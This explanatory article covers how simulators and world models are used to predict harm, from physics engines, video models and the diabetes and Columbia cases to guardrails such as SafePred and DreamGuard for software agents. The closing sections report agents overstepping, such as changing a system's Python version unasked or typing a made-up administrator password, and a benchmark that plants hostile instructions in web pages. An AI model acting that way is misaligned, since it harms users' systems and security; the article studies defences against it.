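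Contact is still hard to simulate with the physics engines used in robotics. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* that physics engines can help with contact-heavy tasks, but are difficult to tune and take a lot of work to extend to many kinds of object, especially liquids and things that bend. They work at Google DeepMind and were presenting a rival method, so they had a reason to emphasise these problems. But Davis and Marcus had already noted that researchers haven't fully worked out the theory of collisions even for rigid solids.

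Engineers also have to choose how to simplify each object. A typical engine treats a string as a rule that two objects can't be more than a certain distance apart. Such a string can go slack but can't tangle, knot or unravel. More detail doesn't always help, because it requires more calculation and more information about the scene. Davis and Marcus think a physics student who treats an ordinary pendulum's weight as a point moving on a circle may get a more accurate answer than the engine.

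Some everyday processes lack a good model. An ordinary household has about a dozen kinds of cutting tool, and most people know that scissors won't cut firewood. But Davis and Marcus say it would be hard to find good models of such cutting in the physics or engineering literature. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use simulation to test a robot that handles a kitchen knife.

### Do viewers notice?

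An engineer watching the simulation may not notice these errors. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, found that animation helps people judge motion accurately when only one kind of information matters, such as the path of an object's centre, but not when the motion is more complex.

Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, asked people what happens to a pendulum's weight if its string breaks at the highest point of a swing. The weight is momentarily still, so it falls straight down, but most of those who got it wrong on paper drew a curved path. When people watched animations, they recognised that path as wrong.

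Viewers did much worse with an animated satellite that spun in space while its solar panels opened. Opening the panels spreads out the satellite's mass, which slows its spin. If the panels double its moment of inertia, 10 turns per minute should become 5. Viewers rejected animations in which the satellite stopped or reversed, but they found it just as natural for the satellite to keep spinning at the same rate, speed up, or slow by the wrong amount as to slow correctly.

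Expertise may not improve people's physical intuitions much. In related tests with rolling wheels, 20 physics teachers had much the same intuitions as students when they had to answer immediately, although they could solve the problems with time and paper. This suggests that an engineer should calculate whether a simulation conserves energy and momentum instead of judging it by eye.

O'Sullivan and colleagues measured how much error people accept in a collision between two simulated balls. On average, viewers accepted a delay of 60 milliseconds between the impact and the response. They also accepted extra speed after the collision more readily than lost speed, and an angle between the balls that was too wide more readily than one that was too narrow.

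Errors of this size can matter for injury. Suppose viewers are equally tolerant of a car that brakes 60 milliseconds late. If the car is traveling at 17 mph and then brakes hard, the delay would raise its impact speed from 6 mph to about 8 mph.

The more accurate simulation can even look less plausible. *Simulating Object Stacking Using Stack Stability*, a student project, tested a new stacking method and the engine in Unity, a popular program for making games, against real objects. The new method was more accurate in most tests, but users found Unity's version more visually plausible. One student project is weak evidence, though it fits the earlier experiments.

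### Video models and the laws of motion

Video models produce realistic pictures without a physics engine. Google DeepMind's Veo 2 uses a neural network trained to remove noise from compressed versions of videos. To generate a new video, the model starts with random noise and applies the network repeatedly until the noise becomes a clip.

This procedure doesn't specify the strength of gravity or require momentum to stay constant. The model can learn such regularities from its training videos, but only to the extent that they help it remove noise. A ball that falls with slightly wrong acceleration still looks a lot like a real falling ball.

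One test, Physics-IQ, compares generated clips with recordings of real events. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that this measures how closely a clip resembles a recording, not whether it obeys a physical law. In their own test, eight video models are each given a starting picture and a description of an experiment. Each model generates four clips for each of 40 experiments, for a total of 1,280 clips.

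A program then tracks the objects and checks relationships that don't depend on the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v should rise to a height of v²/(4g) and land v²/g away, so the height should be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed or the strength of gravity. The program can measure the height and distance in pixels.

For most measurements, the program converts an error e into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula

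score = 1 / (1 + |e|/a)

where a sets how strictly to mark that experiment. Suppose one pendulum is four times as long as another. Its swings should take twice as long, because the square of the ratio between the times should equal the ratio between the lengths. If they take only 1.5 times as long in the video, the squared ratio is 2.25 instead of 4, an error of about 44 per cent. With the value of a for this experiment, 0.2, the score is 0.31.

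Physics makes up 85 per cent of the total score. The other 15 per cent comes from a visual check, in which another AI model judges whether the right objects stay visible and move continuously. A clip that scores below 80 out of 100 on this check gets no credit for physics.

| Experiment | Best model (out of 100) | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99 | 93 |
| Light reflecting off a surface | 96 | 0 |
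| A thrown ball | 39 | 0 |
| A falling ball | 35 | 18 |
| A collision between equal masses | 26 | 5 |
| Melting ice that contains a stone | 15 | 0 |
| Average over all 40 experiments | 58 | 19 |

The falling-ball clips all passed the visual check, but their average score was 26.6. Visual consistency accounts for 12 to 15 of those points, so the clips earned only about 14 to 17 per cent of the credit available for physics.

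All the models scored zero for physics in the stone experiment. While the ice floats, it displaces enough water to support the stone's weight. Once the ice melts, the stone sinks and displaces only its own volume. For a 100-gram stone with a volume of 40 millilitres, the displaced volume falls by 60 millilitres, so the water level drops. People find this hard too. Proffitt and Kaiser's subjects did no better than chance on a similar puzzle about a bolt moved from a toy boat into the water.

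Gao and colleagues tested their program on 480 simple animations with correct physics, and it gave them an average physics score of 97.5. The program therefore works well on clean images, though it might still lose track of objects in messier generated clips. When ranking pairs of clips, it agreed with a human judge 52 per cent of the time, while human judges agreed with each other 57 per cent of the time. The low agreement between people is another reason not to rely on how a clip looks.

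In *Physion-Eval* (2026), Du, Zou and colleagues used expert reviewers instead of measurements to check generated videos of scenes chosen because physics matters in them. The reviewers found at least one physical error in 83.3 per cent of the videos that showed the action from outside, and in 93.5 per cent of those that showed it from a participant's viewpoint, which is closer to what a robot's camera records. These figures don't show how often an error would change a verdict about harm, because a misplaced shadow could count as an error just as a hand passing through a blade could.

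Researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. *PVBench* (2026) divides physical plausibility and related qualities into 46 dimensions and describes the plausibility of generated video as still poorly measured. But Gao and colleagues' results are discouraging for injury prediction, because even the best model scored only 26 on a simple collision.

### Testing robots inside generated video

An engineer may not need exact physics to tell which of two robot control programs works better. Choromanski and colleagues tested this with a version of Veo 2 that they had further trained on robot recordings. The model receives an image of the scene and a series of planned arm positions, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The control program responds to these images with new movements, and the process repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and record whether the robot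 completed its task.

The team compared eight versions of a control program on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes in a particular compartment of a box. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The team reports that the video model ranked the eight versions accurately and that its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

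They then tested one version in unfamiliar scenes. The model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would matter least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

The team also measured ranking errors using mean maximum rank violation. For each program, this measure takes the largest real difference in success rate between that program and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. If two programs really succeed 80 and 60 per cent of the time and the model predicts 40 and 30 per cent, the measure is 0 because the order is correct, even though both predictions are half the true value. If the model reversed the order, the measure would be 0.2. In the test with unfamiliar scenes, it was 0.06.

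The team also used AI to add hazards to pictures of the robot's workspace, to search for dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

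These discoveries are useful because the team could look for such failures without risking anyone's hand. But the paper gives only examples of failures the method found. It doesn't report how many dangerous behaviours the method missed or how many of its warnings were false. The video also shows contact without giving a force, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the gripper would brush the hand or crush it.

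The pictures were also least reliable during contact. In one clip, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The team says interactions with a lot of contact remain difficult to simulate, particularly with small objects, and that it can't yet generate consistent views from several cameras for a minute or more.

### When a rough model is good enough

The Veo experiment supports the common argument that a rough simulator can still rank options correctly. The ranking holds when the simulator's errors affect every option about equally, or are small compared with the real differences between the options. For example, a simulator with the overly soft spring halves every force but still ranks a gentle movement as safer than a violent one. It can't show whether either movement stays below the limit for a person's chest.

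The ranking can be wrong if errors affect some options more than others. Suppose program A picks up small objects and succeeds in 80 per cent of real trials, while program B pushes large ones and succeeds in 70 per cent. If errors in the generated video turn 30 per cent of A's successes into failures but only 10 per cent of B's, the predicted rates are 56 and 63 per cent, and the worse program ranks higher. An engineer relying on a ranking therefore needs real trials of the kinds of action being compared.

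A rough model is also useful if its errors are always on the safe side. A box drawn round a whole robot arm touches everything the arm touches, so with a short enough time step, a check that uses the box can raise false alarms but can't miss a contact that the arm's exact shape would have revealed. The box round the L-shaped bracket doesn't give the same protection, because it changes the object's balance as well as enlarging its outline.

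Some questions don't need a simulation. Davis and Marcus give the example of a cyclist on a bumpy road who knows that the water in a half-full, closed bottle will stay inside without calculating how it splashes. The same rule, that a closed container keeps its contents inside, covers a box of objects that someone shakes violently, which would be slow and difficult to simulate. Knowledge from outside physics can also work better than a simulation. When a professional pitcher throws a baseball, an observer can predict where it will go more accurately from the pitcher's known skill than from a rough estimate of the ball's speed and angle.

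Engineers can use simple rules like these to set limits on harm. An object dropped from one metre can't land faster than about 4.4 metres per second, however it tumbles. A robot arm that reaches 1.3 metres from a fixed base can't touch a person who stays two metres away, whatever its program does. These rules are reliable only while their conditions hold. A closed container keeps its contents in only if they can't break it, and the arm rule covers only the arm. If the robot lets go of a mug at full reach, one metre above the floor, while moving it outwards at 2 metres per second, the mug lands 2.2 metres from the base, where the person is standing.

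## Measuring how far a simulator departs from reality

Engineers can measure a limit such as an arm's reach directly, but most questions about injury are harder to answer, so they use a simulator. To find out how wrong the simulator is, they set up the same situation both in the simulator and in the real world and compare what happens.

### Matched tests and the validated range

The robot arm may hit a worker's chest, where the limit for a brief blow is 280 newtons. To check the force by simulation, an engineer first writes down the exact question, such as whether it stays below that limit at every speed up to 0.6 metres per second.

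Next, the engineer states how much harm a wrong prediction could cause. If the simulation is the only safeguard and an error could lead to a broken rib, the simulator needs a lot of testing. If the arm also has a force sensor that stops it on contact, an error would do less harm, and lighter testing may be enough.

The engineer then drives the arm into a dummy with a force gauge in its chest and repeats each collision in the simulator with the same speed and masses. Suppose these are the results:

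| Speed | Measured force | Simulated force | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 93 N | 89 N | −4% |
| 0.4 m/s | 190 N | 179 N | −6% |
| 0.6 m/s | 296 N | 268 N | −9% |

The simulated forces are about 6 per cent too low on average, but the error grows with speed. At 0.6 metres per second, the simulator predicts a force within the limit when the real force exceeds it. Engineers should decide how much error they will accept before they run the tests, because once they see a 9 per cent error, they can easily find reasons to accept it.

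The last step is to record the validated range, meaning the conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with real measurements and found it accurate enough. Here the range might be this arm, the chest of an adult-sized dummy, and speeds between 0.2 and 0.4 metres per second. It wouldn't cover a blow to the head or a gripper holding a screwdriver.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations fit the world. The error that put the falling ball 47 centimetres below the floor was a failure of verification, since the program's law of gravity was right. An engineer can find such an error without a physical test by shortening the time step and seeing whether the answer changes.

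Suppose the engineer shortens the step until the program solves the equations almost perfectly, then uses it for a table-tennis ball dropped from ten metres. The program gives a landing speed of 14 metres per second. A real ball lands at about 8.5 because air resistance slows it, which the equations leave out. Shortening the step further only brings the result closer to 14.

It's best to do verification first, because a numerical error can hide a missing force. Long time steps can delay the simulated ball's landing by as much as air delays the real ball's, so a simulator that leaves out air could still get the landing time right. An engineer who checked only that time would conclude that the simulator worked, even though its ball would be moving far too fast.

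A world model has no written equation of motion to check its predictions against, so engineers have to rely more on validation. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. An engineer can write down that a physics engine is valid for "rigid objects, up to 2 metres per second", but it is much harder to specify which camera images are similar enough to a world model's training data.

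### Noise and the reality gap

In robotics, the reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the world under the same conditions. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey studied it in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They measured how its sensors and motors responded in known conditions and fitted their simulator's equations to the results.

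They then evolved control programs inside the simulator. Each run began with 64 random neural networks. The computer scored networks on a task, combined and altered the better ones, and replaced weaker ones with the offspring. A run needed 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials each, which would have taken 11 hours on a real robot but took an hour or less in simulation.

In half of the runs the task was to avoid obstacles, and in the other half it was to drive towards a lamp. For each task, five runs had no random noise in the simulation, five had as much as the researchers had measured on the real robot, and five had twice as much. Jakobi and colleagues loaded the resulting networks onto the real robot and marked how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average marks out of ten were:

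| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Driving to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One network evolved without noise learned to circle the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it strayed from the route and hit objects on the side where the network was blind.

Too much noise caused a different failure. One network drove well towards the lamp in simulation, but on the real robot it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. When the robot faced the lamp, the readings from both light sensors were slightly below the threshold for driving forwards. The doubled noise in the simulator had kept pushing the readings over that threshold, but the real sensors weren't noisy enough to do so.

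Jakobi and colleagues assigned the scores themselves, and each group had only five runs. The two failures are better evidence than the average scores because the researchers could trace each failure to the noise. They also warn that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

Noise affects injury prediction in the same way. Suppose an arm's planned path passes 2 centimetres from a worker's hand, and its real position varies around that path with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The real arm touches the hand in about 2.3 per cent of passes. A simulator without noise predicts no contact, so it misses these harms. A simulator with double the real noise predicts contact in 16 per cent of passes, which leads to false alarms.

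The evolutionary search found both tricks because it selected for high scores in the simulator. A planner that picks the best-looking action can exploit errors in the same way, and Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 20 available actions would all hurt somebody, and the simulator has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and the planner will choose from any that do. Matched tests on randomly chosen harmful actions would show an error rate of only 5 per cent.

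### Domain randomisation

Engineers often can't measure every quantity a simulator needs. With domain randomisation, they choose random values for the uncertain ones, such as friction, mass, lighting or sensor delay, for each run. A control program that works across the whole range of values is more likely to work in the real world, provided that the real conditions fall within that range.

For the box on the 17-degree ramp, the engineer had entered a single coefficient of friction slightly above 0.306, the value below which the box slides, so the simulated box stayed still. If the engineer instead draws the coefficient at random between 0.25 and 0.40 for each run, the box slides in about 37 per cent of runs, a clear warning that the real box may slide.

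The 37 per cent depends on the range the engineer picked, so it isn't the probability that the real box will slide. A range from 0.10 to 0.40 would have given 69 per cent. With a range from 0.31 to 0.40, the simulated box would never have slid, and a million runs would have looked like strong evidence of safety.

A wide range can also make a driving program too cautious. If it is trained on everything from dry asphalt to ice, it may drive on dry asphalt as if it were icy. Randomisation can vary only the quantities that the simulator contains. If the simulator models the ramp as unbreakable, changing the friction will not make the ramp collapse.

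### Accuracy and recall

Even a large set of matched tests can mislead if engineers summarise the results with the wrong number. Suppose they run 1,000 matched tests, and a test dummy is injured in 10 of the real ones. The simulator correctly predicts no injury in the other 990, but it predicts only 4 of the 10 injuries. Its overall accuracy is 99.4%, although it misses more than half of the injuries.

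| | Harm in reality | No harm in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicts harm | 4 | 0 |
| Simulator predicts no harm | 6 | 990 |

The simulator is right in 994 of 1,000 tests, an accuracy of 99.4 per cent. It predicts 4 of the 10 harms, a recall of 40 per cent. A program that always printed "no harm" would have an accuracy of 99.0 per cent.

Ten harmful cases are also too few to measure recall well. With 4 detected out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 per cent. Estimating a recall of 40 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 harmful cases, or 9,000 tests at one harm per 100 tests. Engineers can collect these cases in fewer tests by staging dangerous situations. This doesn't bias the recall estimate as long as the staged harms resemble the ones that would happen in use.

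Like accuracy, correlation doesn't show how many dangerous behaviours a simulator missed, so the correlation of 0.86 between Google DeepMind's video model and real robot trials leaves that number unknown.

### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, reads a glucose sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. Too large a dose causes dangerously low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can make a person lose consciousness.

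Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to test such systems before anyone wore them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in place of animal trials on 18 January 2008, according to a presentation by one of the simulator's developers, Cobelli (2022). Three months later, a human trial in Virginia received approval based entirely on simulation.

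*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes how the simulator combines a model of the patient with models of particular pumps and the errors of particular glucose sensors. The simulator runs a day of treatment in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so a day for all 300 virtual patients takes under ten minutes.

*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team created the simulator's 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each virtual patient is a list of numbers for traits such as how fast the stomach empties and how strongly the body responds to insulin. In 2008, the team had reliable data on how these numbers vary together only for adults without diabetes. To create patients with diabetes, including children, they kept that pattern of variation and changed some averages, assuming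 for instance that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults.

The 2008 version also left out two effects that matter when glucose is low. The hormone glucagon makes the liver release glucose, so leaving it out makes low glucose look more dangerous than it is. Insulin acts more strongly once glucose has fallen below a certain level, and leaving that out makes low glucose look less dangerous than it is.

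People using closed-loop systems in trials had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients did. A simulator can get the average glucose right and still underestimate how often hypoglycaemia occurs. Suppose patients' lowest glucose in a day averages 120 milligrams per decilitre in both the simulator and reality, but the standard deviation is 20 in the simulator and 30 in reality. If the values follow a bell curve, glucose falls below 60 on 0.13 per cent of simulated days and 2.3 per cent of real days, which is about 17 times as often.

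In the 2013 version, the team added glucagon and multiplied part of insulin's effect by

1 + r·risk

where r differs between patients. The risk term is zero while glucose is at or above the patient's usual level, grows as glucose falls, and stays constant below 60. They tested this correction, in a simpler model, on data from 32 people whose glucose clinicians had lowered gradually to 50. Dalla Man and colleagues fitted the model to the readings above 60 and used it to predict the rest. The predictions came out too low, as the team had expected, because the simpler model left out the body's own defences against low glucose. Predicting the direction of an error in advance is a stronger test than explaining it afterwards.

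*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports a further comparison, with 24 patients who each ate a dinner and a breakfast on two occasions. The new version of the simulator reproduced the frequency of hypoglycaemia well over those 96 meals. This is good evidence for adults at these meals, but the comparison used only the virtual adults, so it didn't test the adjusted virtual children.

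Dalla Man and colleagues stress that the FDA had accepted both versions of the simulator for a single meal only. A user could enter three meals, but the results wouldn't be realistic because the simulated patients' responses never changed during the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner until a 2017 version added daily rhythms. Exercise, which can cause hypoglycaemia, was still missing when *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* reviewed the simulator.

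The FDA's decision still looks defensible because the simulator replaced only animal trials. The human trials that followed revealed hypoglycaemia that the simulator had missed. A company that went straight from the simulator to the market would have discovered the problem only after customers were using its product.

### Columbia and the Crater formula

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to work out whether the shuttle could return safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how they turned to Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

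p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is its speed at right angles to the surface, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. NASA normally used the formula for small debris, usually ice, that might hit the shuttle during launch.

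| Quantity | Validated limits | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |

The first three values were within the limits, but the foam was three times too thick and 400 times too large. Anyone can still enter such numbers into the formula. The largest cylinder in the tests was 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch across. For a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across, at the same speed and density, the formula gives damage about 11 times deeper. No one had tested whether damage grows at that rate.

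Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this result because the formula had overpredicted damage in tests with small debris, and because they knew it did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But the tests had shown that it overpredicted damage only for small debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the formula's precision outside its validated limits is unknown.

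The fatal damage was to the panels on the front edge of the wing, which Crater didn't cover. For those, the engineers had a similar formula that researchers had calibrated with ice cylinders in 1984. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the 15 impact scenarios had the foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. The analysts reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and concluded that the panel would survive. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did another analysis, and managers never received a full account of the uncertainty.

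Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. That July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a wing-edge panel at 237 metres per second, making a hole 40 centimetres across, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The foam was less dense than ice, but it weighed about 22 times as much as an ice cylinder of the size used in 1984, which weighs about 34 grams.

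A matched test before the flight could have revealed the danger. NASA hadn't tested large debris because it didn't believe any could hit the shuttle. More capable simulation programs existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them for this purpose because comparing them with test results would take time. Crater was available and gave quick answers.

### What regulators ask of a simulation

The procedure in the robot-arm example follows V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. Under the standard, the risk of relying on a model depends on how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Higher risk requires stronger evidence, but the standard sets no numerical pass mark. It also ties a model's credibility to a stated use, so by this approach Crater's record with small debris would not have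 counted as evidence about a large block of foam.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models builds on V&V 40. It covers models based on physics or physiology, such as the diabetes simulator, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. A company that tested a medical robot in a learned world model would therefore get little direct help from it.

The European Union has regulated virtual testing of driverless cars since 2022, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers can use simulation as part of their evidence for approval, but they must document their simulation tools, including the tools' limits, and validate the tools against physical tests.

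The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems are safe using simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The car must drive at least as well as a competent human, which raises the question of what such a driver would have done, as the Santa Monica crash did.

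| | FDA guidance | EU regulation | UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Medical devices | Fully automated vehicles | Automated driving systems |
| Status | Recommendations, 2023 | Law since 2022 | Adopted June 2026 |
| Role of simulation | Can support an application | One part of the evidence | One part, with track and road tests |

The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. UN News (2026) expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the secretary of the working group behind them expected January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date fits the 1958 agreement,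 which normally gives countries at least six months' notice of a new regulation.

The draft UN rules also rely on more than one number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough to sell. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on this argument, on how the company manages safety and on monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for a technology that can face so many situations, but it leaves the assessor to notice if a manufacturer reports 99.4 per cent accuracy and omits the recall.

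The monitoring could eventually provide better figures for recall. Cars must record safety-relevant data, so a manufacturer can rebuild each real collision in its simulator and check whether the simulator predicts it. This is a matched test whose real-world half took place on a public road. Each collision the simulator fails to reproduce is a missed harm.

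## Software agents that predict the result of a command

A software agent acts on files, accounts and online services, so a check on its actions can't use impact speed to estimate injury. Most of these agents are language models, programs that learn from text to produce text, with tools to click, type, run commands and send messages. They can still hurt people. An agent that tidies a clinic's database may delete the record of a patient's penicillin allergy, and one that answers email may send a woman's new address to the man she moved to get away from.

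Nobody has equations for what happens when an agent deletes a record or presses "Share", so engineers often use a language model as the simulator and prompt it to predict the result.

### SafePred and the base Python version

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a project written in the programming language Python. The code won't run with the computer's current version of Python. The usual solution is a virtual environment, a separate folder with its own Python that only this project uses. Nobody has told the agent to create one, so it proposes to change the computer's version, which other software on the computer relies on.

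SafePred holds the command back and sends a description of the situation to its world model, in this case a language model. The description contains the text on the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of written safety policies. The check then works like this:

| Stage | In the Python example |
|---|---|
| Predict the short-term effect | The version changes and the project runs |
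| Predict the long-term effect | The package manager and important services stop working, and repair may mean reinstalling the system |
| Compare both with the policies | The action breaks a rule against irreversible changes, if the list has one |
| Pass or block | Block the action, explain why and ask for another |

A fixed formula turns the broken policies into a risk score, and SafePred blocks any action that scores above a threshold. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action, such as using a virtual environment, which goes through the same check. A guard that checked only the current step would probably have allowed the first command, because it fixes the immediate problem.

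SafePred's world model produces a written prediction of whether an action will help the task, create an obstacle that nobody can undo, or lead away from the goal. Chen and colleagues avoid the step-by-step loop that simulated the falling ball because errors build up when a model predicts every later screen, and because something outside the agent's control can change the screen at any point. Their method is quicker, but it gives engineers no intermediate states to inspect when the forecast turns out wrong.

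SafePred blocks a command only if a policy covers the predicted outcome, so it may allow a command even when the world model correctly predicts that the package manager will break. It takes its policies from safety documents and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. In one case, an agent was asked for the administrator's password and was about to type a made-up one into the command. SafePred flagged this, and the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the real password.

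### Three tasks out of 44

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two sets of tasks, WASP and OS-Harm. WASP plants hostile instructions in web pages that the agent reads. OS-Harm uses ordinary desktop programs and includes tasks in which the agent's own bad judgement causes the harm. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, acted as the agent, and Qwen3-Max made the predictions. Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which judges each step without predicting later effects.

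| Share of tasks | No guard | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: agent followed the policies | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| OS-Harm: agent finished the task | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP: agent followed the policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: agent finished the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

The largest gains were on WASP, where Chen and colleagues class all the risks as immediate. SafePred is distinctive in predicting delayed harm, but only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve any. The agent followed the policies in 41 of those tasks (93.2 per cent) without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred, so the evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm comes from three tasks. When the researchers removed the long-term prediction, compliance fell back to about 93 per cent, which suggests that the prediction accounted for those three. The agent also complied in all 44 tasks when its instructions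 included a general safety reminder, but it finished only one of them.

The researchers also took the policies for each test set from the paper that introduced it, so SafePred had the rules behind the test. A company would have to write its own policies and might leave something out. On OS-Harm, using SafePred nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed and tripled the time per task.

### DreamGuard's faster forecast

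*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small neural network. In its example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together the steps leak the file.

Like the safety filter for the robot arm, DreamGuard keeps a latent state, here a summary of everything the agent has done so far, and predicts how the proposed action will change it. From the predicted state it calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. To train the second score, the researchers give each step before a harmful action a target, which is smaller for earlier steps. With a decay setting of 2, for instance, the last step before the leak gets a target of 1, the step before that 0.61, and the one before that 0.37.

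A DreamGuard check takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests. On SafetyDrift, the test set that also supplied its training data, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs and 3.7 per cent of safe ones. Those percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so the sample was probably small. On three test sets it was not trained on, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 10 to 29 per cent.

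Lin and colleagues count an unsafe run as detected if DreamGuard intervenes at any point, even after the damage is done. They also report that SafePred flagged only 15 to 38 per cent of unsafe runs across the four test sets, far below what its developers' results suggest. This suggests that the developers' results may not carry over to other tasks. It doesn't settle how good SafePred is, because Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor and SafePred depends heavily on the policies it receives.

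### Four models with and without prediction

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran a more independent test of the whole approach, using four acting models in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with rules about who may use which tools and see which information. IS-Bench contains household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

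Each model worked under three settings. With no prediction, it acted on its own reasoning. With optional prediction, it could query a world model about an action but could ignore the result. With enforced prediction, the world model checked proposed actions before the agent took them, and the agent had to revise any that the world model blocked. The same language model usually acted and predicted.

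On digital work, the safety score starts at 100 and falls when the agent breaks access or privacy rules, and the completion score gives credit for partly finished tasks. On household tasks, "safe success" is the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed every safety check. These are the results without prediction and with enforced prediction:

| Acting model | Safety, digital work | Completion, digital work | Safe success, household |
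|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 → 85.10 | 83.63 → 82.41 | 22.98% → 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 → 72.20 | 88.07 → 88.16 | 20.38% → 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 → 74.50 | 85.69 → 77.26 | 28.29% → 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 → 78.29 | 89.81 → 85.15 | 27.50% → 26.00% |

Enforced checking raised all four models' safety scores on digital work. GLM's score rose the most, by about 10 points, but its task completion fell by more than 8 points. With checking, the models processed 6.3 times as much text per task on digital work and 3.2 times as much on household tasks.

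Some of these differences are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen without prediction three times on digital work and got safety scores of 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be due to chance. Qwen's gain of 8 points and GLM's gain of 10 are more convincing.

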